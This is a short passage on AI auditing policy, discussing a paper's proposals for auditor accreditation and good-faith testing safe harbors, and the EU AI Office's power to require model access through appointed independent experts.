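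*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends an accreditation program for auditors and a nonprofit body to oversee them, which would move part of the decision away from the developer. If such a body had already vetted an evaluator, a developer would have less room to object to her ties. But accreditation would suit established firms better than a lone professor. The paper also recommends "safe harbors", legal protections for people who test models in good faith. These would help her study the public product without the company's approval, but they wouldn't give her access to activations or to a model without safeguards.

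According to RUSI, the European Union's AI Office can legally require access to general-purpose models to evaluate them, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. A researcher turned away by a developer could in principle examine its model as one of those experts. She would presumably still have to disclose her ties, but to the AI Office, which doesn't sell AI models.
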